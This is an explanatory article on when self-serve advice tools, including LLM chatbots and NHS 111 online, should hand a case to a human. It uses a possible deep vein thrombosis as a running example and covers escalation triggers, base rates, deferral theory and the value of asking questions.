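# When a self-serve AI adviser should hand a case to a human

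## What a self-serve advice tool has to decide

A self-serve advice tool answers questions about symptoms, medicines, investments, tax or law without a human adviser. Some tools lead the user through a fixed tree of questions, and others are chatbots built on large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Both kinds work mainly from what the user enters, so a case can look simple only because a decisive fact is missing or wrong. Some of these cases need a human adviser. Passing a case to one is called *escalation*, and the rule, score or model judgement that causes it is the *trigger*.

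A user types "leg sore maybe pulled it". Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) wrote this opening for a test of how chatbots handle a first message, in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*. It suggests a strained muscle, for which rest and a painkiller would be reasonable advice. Only later in the script does the user mention that one calf is swollen, that they took a long ride the day before, and that they are on hormonal contraception. Together, these facts point to a possible deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in a leg vein that can travel to the lungs and kill. *DVT (deep vein thrombosis)*, a patient page from the NHS, the British health service, lists swelling in one leg as a symptom. It also lists journeys of more than four hours and contraception containing oestrogen as things that make a clot more likely. The NHS advises anyone who suspects a clot to get an urgent appointment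 with a family doctor (GP) or contact 111, its urgent-care line, and to call an ambulance if they also have chest pain or breathlessness. The user in the script has neither, so the right advice is a same-day examination.

Facts about a case can matter far more in combination than separately. In *Travel-Related Venous Thrombosis*, Cannegieter, Doggen and colleagues (2006) compared 1,906 Dutch patients who had a first clot with matched controls, mostly the patients' own partners, and found that a journey of more than four hours roughly doubled the odds of a clot. Oral contraceptives alone raise the risk about fourfold. For women who took the pill and made such a journey by car, bus or train, they estimated the odds at about 20 times those of women who did neither (2 × 4 × 2.4, where 2.4 is the interaction between the two). The interaction factor is rough because the women's partners were nearly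 all men, so there was no proper control group for the pill and the researchers had to estimate the interaction from the patients alone. Even so, a tool that had information about the journey but not the pill would understate the relative risk about tenfold.

### Answer, ask or escalate

At each turn the tool can answer, ask another question, or escalate the case to a human. If it responded to the sore leg right away by suggesting rest and a painkiller, it would be making a *premature recommendation*, which is advice given before asking for the facts that could change it.

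A *probing question* is one whose answer could change the advice or cause an escalation. For a user with a sore leg, asking whether one calf is bigger than the other is a probing question, but asking which leg is sore is not. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) includes a similar test in its instructions for a language model that has to choose between answering, clarifying and abstaining. In one version, the model should clarify only if at least two plausible readings of the question lead to different answers, each of which it can reliably give. If the other readings would make no difference, it should just answer. The test is about ambiguous wording, but it can be applied fairly easily to missing facts. Questions also make a message longer, and as Hua and colleagues point out, a user who is ill and tired may not finish a long message and so may miss the questions at the end.

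*Abstention*, the third action in those instructions, means that the model refuses to give an answer, whatever happens to the case next. A chatbot that replies that it cannot help with leg pain has abstained, but it has not escalated the case to anyone who could examine the leg. Telling the user to see a doctor goes further, but it is still not a handover, because the user has to act on it. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) reviewed four real-life studies of tools that sort patients by urgency. In one of them, on an American self-triage tool for COVID-19, 53% of the patients whom the tool rated as emergencies did not visit an emergency department in the next 48 hours, though some may not have needed to.

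The timing of a human takeover matters. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. When a chat had gone beyond what the AI system could do, human takeover brought customer ratings and repeat attempts to levels statistically indistinguishable from those of all-human chats, though the chats took longer. When the customer was already upset, takeover helped much less. Customer service is very different from medical advice, but the result is a reason not to assume that a tool can always fall back on escalation after a string of fruitless questions.

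### Where hidden complexity comes from

*Hidden complexity* is a fact that would change the right advice, or call for a human, but that the user's input omits or misstates. The user may not know that the fact matters, may play it down, or may give a false answer. Or the tool's designers may not have provided for the user's situation. These cases should be distinguished because asking another question helps in only some of them.

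The user knows about the long ride and the pill but has no reason to mention them in a message about a sore leg. A probing question works well here, provided the tool can identify the right one to ask, because the user has no motive to hide a car journey.

Playing a fact down is harder to deal with. "Maybe pulled it" does this to some extent by offering a harmless explanation along with the symptom. Embarrassed users play down more. *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information* (Levy, Scherer and colleagues, 2018) reports two online surveys of 4,510 American adults, most of whom had withheld at least one of seven kinds of relevant information from a clinician. Common reasons were not wanting to be judged or lectured about how harmful their behaviour was. The samples were not random, and the surveys concerned human clinicians, so people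 may be more or less frank with a machine. Asking about something the user can observe, such as whether one calf is visibly larger, probably leaves less room for playing things down than asking how bad the problem is.

Asking more questions of the same sort does little to catch a false answer. *The online pharmacies selling weight-loss jabs inappropriately* describes an undercover test by Which?, the British consumer group. The buyer was overweight, but not enough to qualify for the injections on weight alone, so they falsely claimed to have high blood pressure, a condition that would have made the purchase legitimate. They also gave a fake GP address. Four online pharmacies sent the drug. Four others refused a consultation without genuine GP details, and two asked for documents to prove the blood pressure. Superdrug, one of the four suppliers, replied that its clinician had used clinical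 judgement on the information provided. A human had therefore decided that case and still approved the sale, because the decision relied on the same false answers.

The General Pharmaceutical Council, Britain's pharmacy regulator, has drawn roughly that conclusion. Its *Online pharmacies to strengthen safeguards to prevent unsafe supply of medicines* sets out updated guidance that bars prescribers of high-risk medicines from relying on an online questionnaire alone. They must verify the answers independently through a timely two-way exchange with the person, the clinical records, or the person's GP or another provider. The Council's *Survey on guidance for registered pharmacies providing pharmacy services at a distance* (2025) adds that all online prescribing should offer some means of two-way communication between the person and the prescriber.

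The remaining situation is one for which the tool has no question. Lewis (2020), in *Patient with rheumatoid arthritis with deep vein thrombosis*, describes a young, fit non-smoker whom a minor injuries unit sent away with a diagnosis of calf strain. A scan later the same day showed a clot. The relevant fact was his rheumatoid arthritis, which is not on the NHS page's list of risk factors. A tool that took its questions from that list would never have asked about it, though a question about swelling might still have caught his case. Gaps of this kind can show up as clusters of similar errors. *Performance of a new symptom checker in patient triage*, a Canadian study of a prototype, reports that several of the urgent cases the tool underrated were injuries to the far ends of the limbs. The user's answers cannot fix such a gap, so the tool needs some sign that the case lies outside its range,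 and then a person to send it to.

### Two errors and who pays for them

A *missed escalation* is a case that needed a human but that the tool completed itself. An *unneeded escalation* is a case that the tool sent to a human but could have completed itself. In health care, the matching errors of urgency are *under-triage*, when the advice is less urgent than the case required, and *over-triage*, when it is more urgent.

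*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) reduces the choice to two quantities, the human labour an escalation uses and the larger loss from a wrong action. Their ratio determines how sure a tool should be before it acts. A tool that escalates everything saves no work. In the paper's model, both losses fall on the same person, which makes the trade-off simple. With an advice tool, they fall on different people. A missed escalation harms the user, who may be left with an untreated clot or a wrong tax return. An unneeded one burdens the staff who take the referrals and the other people in their queue.

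*Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* notes that triage systems tend to avoid risk, and that a cautious system can add to the workload it was supposed to reduce. Over-triage also has drawbacks for the user. *A Symptom-Checker for Adult Patients Visiting an Interdisciplinary Emergency Care Center*, which found over-triage in 17.69% of cases, lists unnecessary referrals and excess medical treatment among them. This is why Hua and colleagues count sending everyone with a sore leg to the emergency department as a failure, along with not asking about clots.

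An escalation may have been needed even if the human found nothing wrong. *Lowering DVT-Related ED Visits via a Primary Care POCUS Pathway* reports 85 low-urgency emergency visits for leg scans at one institution, which turned up six leg clots and one lung clot. The other visits may still have been needed, because a swollen calf after a long ride needs a scan whether or not the scan finds anything. Most scans for clots find nothing, even when clinicians have chosen the patients. In *Proximal venous ultrasound with risk stratification safely excludes deep venous thrombosis*, 18.4% of Swedish emergency patients with a suspected clot had one. Whether a case needed a human depends on the facts that could have been found beforehand, and somebody has to judge that. Studies therefore often use *concordance*, the share of cases in which the tool's outcome agrees with a professional's independent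 assessment. This standard is workable but imperfect, because professionals disagree with each other.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, 50 need a human. The trigger catches 80% of those 50 and correctly leaves 90% of the other 950 with the AI adviser.

| | Needs a human | Does not need a human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Completed by the tool | 10 | 855 | 865 |
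| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of cases needing a human that the trigger escalates, here 40 of 50, or 80%. *Specificity* is the share of cases not needing a human that it leaves with the tool, 855 of 950, or 90%. *Precision* is the share of escalated cases that needed a human, 40 of 135, or about 30%. *Coverage* is the share of all cases that the tool completes without a human, 865 of 1,000, or 86.5%.

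So seven in ten of the cases that reach the human advisers did not need them, although the trigger makes the right call on nine simple cases out of ten. The cause is the base rate, the share of all cases that need a human. Simple cases outnumber the others by 19 to 1, and a tenth of a large group is more than four-fifths of a small one. With base rate $b$, sensitivity $s$ and specificity $c$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{sb}{sb + (1-c)(1-b)}$$

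The same trigger would have a precision of 67% if 200 of the 1,000 cases needed a human, but only about 7% if 10 did. A trigger's precision in one service is therefore a poor guide to how it would perform in another.

Suppose the tool gets all the simple cases right and gives wrong advice in the 10 it should have handed over but missed. Then 10 of its 865 completed cases are wrong, or 1.2%, and the operator can truthfully advertise that nearly 99% are correct. Most of that accuracy comes from the base rate. If the trigger were switched off, 95% of completed cases would still be correct. Halving its sensitivity to 40% would give 96.6%, but the tool would miss 30 people instead of 10. A tool with no trigger, in a service where only 1% of cases need a human, would have an error rate of 1.0%, which is lower than that of the tool in the example. Judging the trigger requires knowing what happened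 to the 50 cases that needed a human.

One study in the review by Alamoudi and colleagues compared Omaolo, a Finnish online symptom checker, with nurses' own assessments of 877 patients. By the study's definition, 97.6% of the tool's assessments were safe. Sensitivity was 62.6%, exact concordance with the nurses was 53.7%, and 151 patients (17.2%) got advice less urgent than the nurse's. Most of those 151 assessments still counted as safe, because an assessment was unsafe only if the nurse rated the patient urgent and the tool did not. The researchers reviewed 21 critical assessments individually and found no case in which patient safety had suffered. That is reassuring about those patients, but the 97.6% figure does not measure how well the tool identifies people who need more urgent care.

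### Why missed escalations go uncounted

Unnecessary escalations are easier to notice than missed ones. In the worked example, human advisers see all 135 escalated cases and will soon notice that 95 of them were routine. Nobody reopens the other 865 cases, which include the 10 misses. An operator who hears only from annoyed staff will be inclined to make the trigger less sensitive, which will reduce complaints but may cause more misses.

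Reviewing a sample of completed cases is of limited help. A random 100 of the 865 would contain about one miss on average, and 29% of the time it would contain none. The reviewer also has to find out what the user left out, which the transcript may not show. Independently assessing each user avoids that problem but is expensive. A Dutch study of a triage app, also in the review by Alamoudi and colleagues, compared the app with a nurse's assessment for only 126 of 4,456 respondents. None of the four studies in the review reported a serious adverse event attributable to the tool, but none had assessed adverse events.

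The alternative is to start from the harm and work back. Kang, Schreiber and colleagues (2025) did this for human clinicians in *Delayed Venous Thromboembolism Diagnosis and Mortality Risk*. They studied 3,525 patients at two American health systems who had a clot confirmed within 30 days of a primary-care visit where the notes recorded symptoms of one. About four in five were diagnosed more than 24 hours after the visit, often because the clinician had attributed the symptoms to a condition the patient was already known to have. At the larger system, 8.33% of patients diagnosed late died within 30 days, compared with 2.52% of those diagnosed promptly. At the smaller system, the difference was slight and could easily be chance. Some of the clots may have formed after the visit, so some delays may not have been misses. Still, clinicians who see patients in person miss clots often enough that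 a fair test of a tool would compare its misses with theirs.

The method required visit notes, scans, prescriptions and deaths to be in the same records. An advice tool could use it only if someone linked the tool's transcripts to what later happened to users, and even then the count would miss undiagnosed clots.

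## How a tool can detect that a case is complex

A trigger for handing a case to a human can draw on the user's answers, outside records and data from earlier cases. Designers write some triggers in advance, as exclusion rules, contradiction checks or checks against records. Others depend on a number that software computes. These include confidence thresholds, tests for unusual inputs, and models trained to defer to a human.

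### Rules and checks written in advance

An *exclusion rule* names a fact that puts a case outside the tool's range. The designers decide which cases the tool must not complete, write a question that would reveal each one, and attach an escalation to the answer. For the sore leg, the rule might send every user with one swollen calf to a clinician. Anyone can read and check such a rule, and it gives the same result every time. It misses any fact that no question covers, such as the rheumatoid arthritis of Lewis's patient, and it cannot detect false answers.

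A score's result also depends on how the software treats unanswered questions. Suppose a score gives one point each for a swollen calf, a long journey and contraception containing oestrogen, and sends anyone with two points to a clinician. A user who has confirmed the journey and left the rest blank could have anything from one to three points. Software that counts blanks as "no" will record one point and finish the case without a clinician. A safer method is to work out the lowest and highest possible scores and ask about the blanks only if those scores lead to different outcomes. Someone who has ruled out the swelling and the journey cannot reach two points, so the software doesn't need to ask about contraception.

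*Unknown is not normal* (2026) compares these methods on clinical risk scores. With 30% of the values missing, counting them as normal gave the right result in 89.9% of cases. Asking about every missing value raised that to 99.7%, with 1.9 questions per case. Working from the possible range reached the same accuracy with 1.1 questions. With half the values missing, counting them as normal gave the right result in 82.4% of cases, and the other two methods both did so in 99.4%. These figures assume that the software extracted every stated value correctly, so they test the decision rule and provide little evidence of how well a tool would handle a user's own description.

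A *contradiction check* compares answers that cannot both be true, or that rarely go together. The designers list the pairs, and the software compares them as the user answers. If it finds a mismatch, such as a user saying she takes no medicines and later mentioning the contraceptive pill, it asks another question or escalates the case. Financial regulators expect automated investment advisers to run such checks. The checks catch slips, misunderstandings and careless lies, but they miss consistent false stories and omissions, because neither produces a contradiction.

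A *record check* compares the user's answers with a source that the user does not control. The tool has to establish who the user is, get permission to see the record, match its entries to the answers, and apply a rule for which differences matter. A pharmacy record could reveal the contraceptive that the user with the sore leg forgot to mention. It could also expose a false claim of high blood pressure, but records are incomplete, so a missing entry is weaker evidence than a conflicting one. Health records will not show yesterday's car journey. Tools that renew prescriptions can rely on these records more than a symptom checker can, because the facts they need are more often already recorded.

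### Scores computed from data

A tool with a *confidence threshold* scores how likely the model's answer is to be right and escalates the case if the score is too low. The score can come from the probabilities the model assigns to its next word, from how often it gives the same answer when run repeatedly, or from asking it for a percentage. The raw score usually needs correcting, so developers compare it with the outcomes of earlier cases and rescale it until it is *calibrated*, meaning that answers with a score of 90%, for example, are right about 90% of the time.

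In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), small language models answer multiple-choice questions and state a score from 0 to 100. The researchers rescale the scores on a separate set of questions, then choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee on the error rate. This kind of guarantee only covers questions like those used to set it. *Answer or Defer?* (2026), a study of AI models reading brain scans, notes that deferral methods generally fit their scores to data similar to the data they will be used on. It also cites audits in which models' average stated confidence in their wrong answers was between 0.82 and 0.97.

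Some tools let the model decide whether to hand over a case, without using a numerical score, but this can be fragile. In *Nudgeability* (2026), replacing a confident sentence in a model's reasoning with a doubtful one changed its delegation rate by a median of 20.6 percentage points, and the change was only weakly related to which problems the model could solve unaided.

A *test for unusual inputs* checks how closely a case resembles earlier ones. The software turns the case into a list of numbers, measures its distance from the nearest past cases, and escalates if the distance exceeds a cutoff. Such a test may catch a rare medicine, an odd combination of conditions or a question about something the tool was never built for. It is a sensible way to handle situations the designers did not provide for, but only if the unusual fact appears in the input. The message "Leg sore maybe pulled it"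 looks ordinary because it leaves out the calf, the journey and the pill.

### Where to set the threshold

All of these scores need a cutoff, and the cutoff should depend on the costs. Let $p$ be the probability of hidden complexity, $L$ the loss from wrong advice, and $c$ the cost of a human. ($c$ stood for specificity in the formula for precision; from here on it is a cost.) Assume for now that the tool's advice is right when nothing is hidden and wrong otherwise, and that the human is always right. Answering then has an expected cost of $p \times L$, and escalating costs $c$. The tool should escalate when

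$$pL > c, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p > \frac{c}{L}$$

If wrong advice costs 100 and handing a case to a human costs 5, the tool should escalate when the probability $p$ that its advice is wrong exceeds 5%. At $p = 4\%$, answering has an expected cost of 4 and escalating costs 5, so the tool should answer if those are the only two options.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju reach the same rule, but state it in terms of the probability of being correct. The tool acts only if that probability is at least $1 - c/L$, here 95%. They also prove that any consistent bias in the tool's estimate raises the expected cost. If the estimate is 10 points too high, the tool will answer cases in which it has only an 85% chance of being right. The expected loss on those cases is 15, three times the cost of a human.

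The rule makes it hard to defend a single confidence threshold for every topic. If the loss from a missed clot is 1,000 and a human still costs 5, the tool should escalate above 0.5%. Advice about a blister could tolerate far more doubt. The values of $L$ and $c$ also depend on who sets them. In the earlier example, an operator who pays the full cost of the human but bears only a tenth of the user's loss would set $L$ at 10 instead of 100, which raises the threshold for escalating from 5% to 50%.

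### From the reject option to learning to defer

The theory behind these thresholds began in pattern recognition, where C. K. Chow worked out in 1970 when a classifier should refuse to classify. This is the *reject option*. Write $x$ for the user's input, $y$ for the right outcome, $f(x)$ for the tool's answer and $\ell$ for the loss from a wrong one. Let $r(x)$ be 1 if the tool escalates and 0 if it answers. Chow's objective, which Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, restate in modern form, is to minimise

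$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-r(x))\,\ell(f(x),y) + r(x)\,c\big]$$

The best policy is to give the answer with the lowest expected loss, or to reject the case if even that loss is above $c$. This applies the earlier rule, $pL > c$, to each case.

It can be hard to put a missed clot and ten minutes of a nurse's time into the same units. Franc and colleagues consider two alternatives that avoid this comparison. The operator can cap the error rate among the answered cases and answer as many as possible, or fix the share of cases to answer and minimize the errors among them. They prove that both problems have the same kind of solution as the problem of weighing errors against staff time. In all three, the tool should rank the cases by expected loss and answer those below a cutoff. An error cap is of little use where complex cases are rare, though, because a tool can meet it without escalating anyone.

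Chow's result also assumes that the probabilities are exactly right. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, show that when the probabilities are wrong, there may be no single threshold that gives the best trade-off. They propose a separate threshold for each possible answer, which in an advice tool could mean requiring more certainty for "rest it" than for "see a doctor today". On images of farmland, their method was more accurate than Chow's at every rejection rate they plotted. But they chose the thresholds on the same test data they reported, which favours their method because it has more thresholds to adjust.

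El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, study the trade-off itself, under the name *selective classification*, or selective prediction. In the notation above, they define coverage $\Phi$ and risk $R$ as

$$\Phi = \mathbb{E}[1-r(x)], \qquad R = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\,(1-r(x))\big]}{\Phi}$$

In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, coverage was 86.5%, and the risk was 10 errors in 865 answers, or 1.2%. El-Yaniv and Wiener ask how much coverage a classifier can keep if it must never be wrong. Their strategy is to keep every candidate rule that fits the training data and answer only when all of them agree. The share of cases it rejects shrinks as the training data grow if the list of candidate rules is finite, but this may not be guaranteed if the list is infinite. In that case, for some distributions, a classifier that must never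 be wrong has to reject everything.

These guarantees hold only if the input determines the right answer, which is what "noise-free" means in the title. Hidden complexity violates that condition because two people can type the same message about a sore leg and need different advice. No rule based only on the message can be right for both.

The reject option treats the human as a fixed cost. *Learning to defer* also takes account of how good the human is. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replace the constant $c$ with the human's own loss:

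$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-r(x))\,\ell(f(x),y) + r(x)\,\ell(h(x,z),y)\big]$$

Here $h$ is the human's decision and $z$ is information that only the human has. If the human does equally well on every case, this reduces to the reject option. Otherwise the two can differ a lot. In an example from Madras and colleagues, a model is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. It would normally pass these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its low confidence.

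Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show what the best rule looks like when all errors cost the same and the human's time is free. The tool should escalate when

$$\max_y P(y \mid x) \le P(\text{human is right} \mid x)$$

To train a model to do this, they add an extra output, "defer", next to the possible answers. If $q$ denotes the model's output probabilities and $m$ the human's answer, the training loss for one case is

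$$-\log q_y(x) \;-\; \mathbf{1}[m=y]\,\log q_{\text{defer}}(x)$$

The first term rewards the model for giving the right answer. The second rewards it for deferring, but only in cases that the human got right. The researchers prove that minimising this loss over all possible models leads to the best rule. They also explain that training the model first and comparing its confidence with the human's afterwards can be a mistake, because a simple model trained to fit every kind of case may fit none of them well. A model trained together with the deferral rule can concentrate on the cases outside the human's strong areas.

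The practical difficulty is getting training data. Each case must have a known right outcome and a human's decision, and the data must include cases that a working tool would have completed itself. Madras and colleagues simulated their human decision-makers because real data were hard to obtain, and Mozannar and Sontag used synthetic experts in several of their tests. An advice service would have human decisions mainly for the cases it had escalated, which don't represent all its cases. It would have to send some apparently simple cases to humans as well, for training.

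### Why confidence is high when a fact is missing

The human's extra information $z$ is a large part of what makes escalation worthwhile, but the tool has to decide whether to escalate without it. Many confidence scores make matters worse by treating the stated inputs as complete. Let $u$ be 1 if there is an unstated complicating fact and 0 if there is not. The true chance that the simple advice is right is

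$$P(\text{right} \mid x) = (1-p)\,P(\text{right} \mid x, u=0) + p\,P(\text{right} \mid x, u=1)$$

A score that treats the inputs as complete estimates only $P(\text{right} \mid x, u=0)$, the chance that the advice is right when no relevant fact is missing. Suppose this is 99%, and the simple advice is always wrong when $u=1$. If $p$, the probability that $u=1$, is 4%, the advice has a 95% chance of being right. If $p$ is 20%, that chance falls to 79%, but the score is still 99%.

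If the user mentions a swollen calf, a strained muscle becomes a less convincing explanation, so the score drops and the tool may well escalate. If she doesn't mention it, the score stays high because the tool lacks the complicating fact. A stricter threshold does not solve this, because a cutoff high enough to escalate her case would also escalate everyone else who typed the same words.

In one example from *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), researchers removed the second half of a user's message, leaving a request for a three-month plan for mild postpartum depression. GPT-5.5 still wrote a detailed plan.

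However, a model can allow for the possibility that its inputs are incomplete. It could have learned that one in 25 people who send this message has something more serious, and lower its confidence accordingly. Some evidence suggests that models already do this a little. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), missing information lowered a model's confidence by about 4.8 points. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) conclude that confidence is largely insensitive to lost information. But their test for missing information removed the correct option from a multiple-choice list and left the patient's details intact, so it did not measure what happens when a user leaves out a symptom.

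Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) ran the most direct test in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*. For each clinical case, they showed a model different parts of the patient's evidence, had it answer repeatedly from each version, and recorded how often it was right. They then trained the model to predict that success rate from the evidence alone, before answering. The confidence score is the probability the model assigns to "answer" when the alternative is "seek more information".

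Besides ordinary calibration, Li and colleagues also require a model's confidence to change by as much as its success rate when the evidence changes. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time with the full evidence and 50% of the time with half of it. If it gives a confidence score of 70% in both cases, it is perfectly calibrated on average, but the score is useless for deciding when to stop asking questions.

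The training improved the models' confidence scores, but more on some tasks than on others. For Kimi K2.6, one of the four models tested, the Brier score (the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, so lower is better) fell from 0.219 to 0.105 on real emergency admissions. Rescaling the original confidence scores lowered it to 0.124, so most of that gain was possible without the new method. But rescaling cannot improve how the scores rank cases, which matters more for a trigger. The training raised the chance that a correct case ranked above an incorrect one from 69% to 84%. It also made confidence follow changes in the evidence more closely, though the improvement was smaller on clinical cases. For Qwen3.8-27B, the measure of this rose from 0.35 to 0.45 on the emergency admissions, compared with 0.27 to 0.72 on questions about Wikipedia articles.

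So a model can learn to allow for missing evidence, but this result may not carry over to a self-serve tool. Li and colleagues always gave the model the patient's history and withheld examinations, scans and test results, whereas a user with a sore leg leaves out parts of the history. Their training also required cases with full records and known answers, and a self-serve tool seldom receives the correct answers for the cases it completes.

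Even a perfect estimate would give the same $p$ to everyone who typed the same message. If $p$ is 4%, one in 25 of these users needs a human, but the tool can't identify which one without getting more information.

### What a question is worth

The reject option and learning to defer do not let a tool ask for more information. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, argue that a single "abstain" option hides the difference between a case that one more fact might settle and a case that needs a clinician. In their tests, however, separating the two did not consistently improve decisions.

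Decision theory has a standard measure of how useful a question is, the *value of information*, which *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. The value is the expected loss from the best decision without the answer, minus the expected loss from the best decision with it. A question is worth asking if its value exceeds the loss that asking adds.

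In the earlier case, $p = 4\%$, $L = 100$ and $c = 5$. The tool can ask a question that puts a burden of 0.5 on the user's time and patience. If the case has hidden complexity, the answer is worrying 90% of the time (the sensitivity, $s$). If it has none, the answer is reassuring 95% of the time (the specificity, $t$). The tool escalates after a worrying answer and gives its advice after a reassuring one.

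Of 1,000 such users, 40 have a hidden complication, and the question catches 36 of them. It also raises a false alarm for 48 of the other 960. The tool escalates these 84 at a total cost of 420. It gives wrong advice to the remaining 4, at a cost of 400. Asking everyone costs another 500. The total is 1,320, or about 1.3 per user, compared with 4 for answering straight away and 5 for escalating everyone. In symbols, with $q$ as the cost of the question, the expected cost of asking is

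$$q + \big[sp + (1-t)(1-p)\big]\,c + (1-s)\,pL$$

A worrying answer raises the probability to 43%, well above the 5% threshold, and a reassuring one lowers it to 0.4%, well below. If both results were on the same side of the threshold, the tool would do the same thing either way and the question would be worthless. The question is worth about 3.2 before subtracting its cost, so it would still be worth asking at six times that cost.

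With these numbers, asking is the best option whenever $p$ is between about 0.9% and 30%, so the 5% threshold for escalating applies only if the tool has no good question left. If a case has a 20% chance of hidden complexity, the tool should ask the user the question before escalating, as long as the delay does no harm.

Researchers have begun to build this calculation into language models. The method in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) keeps a set of guesses about what the user has not said, and asks only if the value of asking, minus a penalty for the question, is higher than the value of acting at once. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, tested a similar rule on four tasks, including medical diagnosis and flight booking. Without any tuning, the rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, by up to 1.36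 points of utility where questions were heavily penalized. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) uses planning problems in which a solver can compute exactly how much each missing fact could change the best decision. No such solver exists for medicine or law, so the estimates of $p$, $s$ and $t$ will be rough.

A tool can also go wrong by judging the value of each question separately. Suppose that neither the journey nor the pill would push the case over the threshold alone, but the two together would. Each question then looks worthless, so the tool asks neither. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, address this by defining a *sufficient set*, a group of missing facts that settles the answer whatever their values turn out to be. The size of the smallest such set measures how much is missing, and the models they tested tended to underestimate it.

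### When users lie, humans err or people leave

The figure of 1.3 assumes that users answer honestly, that the human is right and that nobody leaves. Dishonest or mistaken answers lower the question's sensitivity, but with the other numbers unchanged, asking it is still better than answering straight away if it catches at least about a fifth of the complicated cases. Sensitivity could easily fall below that if most people with something to hide would give the same false answer, and the tool would then do better to check a record.

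If the human gets a share $e$ of the complicated cases wrong, escalating saves less, and the threshold rises from $c/L$ to $c/\big((1-e)L\big)$. With $e = 20\%$, the threshold rises from 5% to 6.25%. Asking then costs about 2.0 per user and escalating everyone costs 5.8, so asking still has the lowest cost. The assumption that the human gets every complicated case right matters more for problems that clinicians often miss too.

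Users who drop out can change which option has the lowest expected cost. The table shows the expected cost per user of asking the question when some users leave at that point, still counting the 0.5 for everyone. Answering stays at 4 and escalating at 5.

| Average loss per user who leaves | 10% leave | 20% leave | 30% leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| 20 | 3.2 | 5.2 | 7.1 |

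If the tool shows its simple advice next to the question, the average loss when a user leaves without answering is 4. Those users still have the advice, so they are no worse off than if the tool had just answered. Asking is then worthwhile unless more than 84% of users leave, but more people will probably skip the question if they already have an answer. If users leave with nothing, those with simple problems lose out too, and the average loss is higher. At a loss of 20, asking stops being worthwhile once 14% leave.

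The table assumes that people with and without hidden complications are equally likely to leave. Those with complications may be more likely to, if they are ill, embarrassed or afraid of being refused. If 30% of them leave and lose the full 100, while 10% of the others leave and lose nothing, the expected loss is 2.3, compared with 1.7 if the same total number had left at random. Asking is still better than answering straight away, but most of the remaining loss now comes from people who never replied, and a count of wrong answers among completed cases would leave them out.

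## Urgent-care triage by fixed questions in NHS 111 online

NHS 111 online is a website that tells people in England where to get help with an urgent health problem. It became available across the country in 2018 as an alternative to phoning 111, and it covers anyone aged five or over. Its designers wrote the questions and outcomes in advance, so the same answers always lead to the same advice.

The questions come from NHS Pathways, the system that 111's telephone staff also use. NHS Digital's guide *How it works* describes its three modules. Module 0 deals with emergencies such as choking, fits, loss of consciousness and suspected heart attacks. Module 1 contains the questions about each symptom. They start with the most dangerous possibilities, so a longer series of questions generally means a less serious problem. Only clinicians can use Module 2, where they re-check earlier outcomes or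 take over cases too complex for the non-clinical staff who answer the phones.

The emergency questions in NHS 111 online fit on one page. *Impact of NHS 111 Online on the NHS 111 telephone service* (Turner, Knowles and colleagues, 2021) explains that the user must confirm that none of six symptoms applies. If the user cannot rule them all out, the website directs them to call 999, the emergency number, and the triage ends. Everyone else enters their age and sex, chooses a symptom and answers questions about it until they reach an outcome, usually a service to contact, often with a time limit. The website does not offer a diagnosis.

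Suppose the user with the sore leg is also short of breath, which could mean a clot has reached her lungs. If she reports a breathing emergency on the opening page, the website tells her to call 999 and asks nothing about her leg. If she decides her breathing isn't bad enough to count as an emergency, she goes on to the questions about her leg.

Later answers can matter just as much. In a made-up branch, answering "yes" to "Is one calf swollen?" leads to a same-day appointment, while "no" leads to a question about whether she can put weight on the leg, and then to self-care. If she answers "no" without having looked at her calves, no later question on that branch corrects the mistake. A tree also handles combinations of facts, such as the journey and the pill, only if its designers wrote a path for them. Ten yes-or-no facts have 1,024 combinations, too many for the designers to write a separate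 path for each.

Users can go back and change an answer, and about one contact in ten included more than one completed triage. Only 2.3% completed three or more, so Turner and colleagues thought people were not repeating the questions until they got an outcome they liked. But a single repeat can change the advice from an ambulance to a GP appointment, and the count does not show why people went back. Some may have been correcting a mistake. One interviewee who got advice to call 999 suspected that they had entered a wrong answer.

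Misunderstood questions are hard to find by testing. *111 online (Get urgent help with 111 online) beta reassessment*, a review on the British government's website, notes that Pathways has too many questions to test users' understanding of each one, and too many routes to test them all in context. One user with a recurring cough did not know how to answer when the website asked whether the cough was new, a question that a telephone adviser could have explained.

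### One symptom at a time

The website has about 120 topics, and the NHS tells users with several symptoms to pick the one that bothers them most. It also says the service cannot give advice about conditions they already know they have. The service can therefore miss a decisive fact, because the symptom that bothers someone most may not be the most dangerous, and a known condition can make an ordinary symptom more serious.

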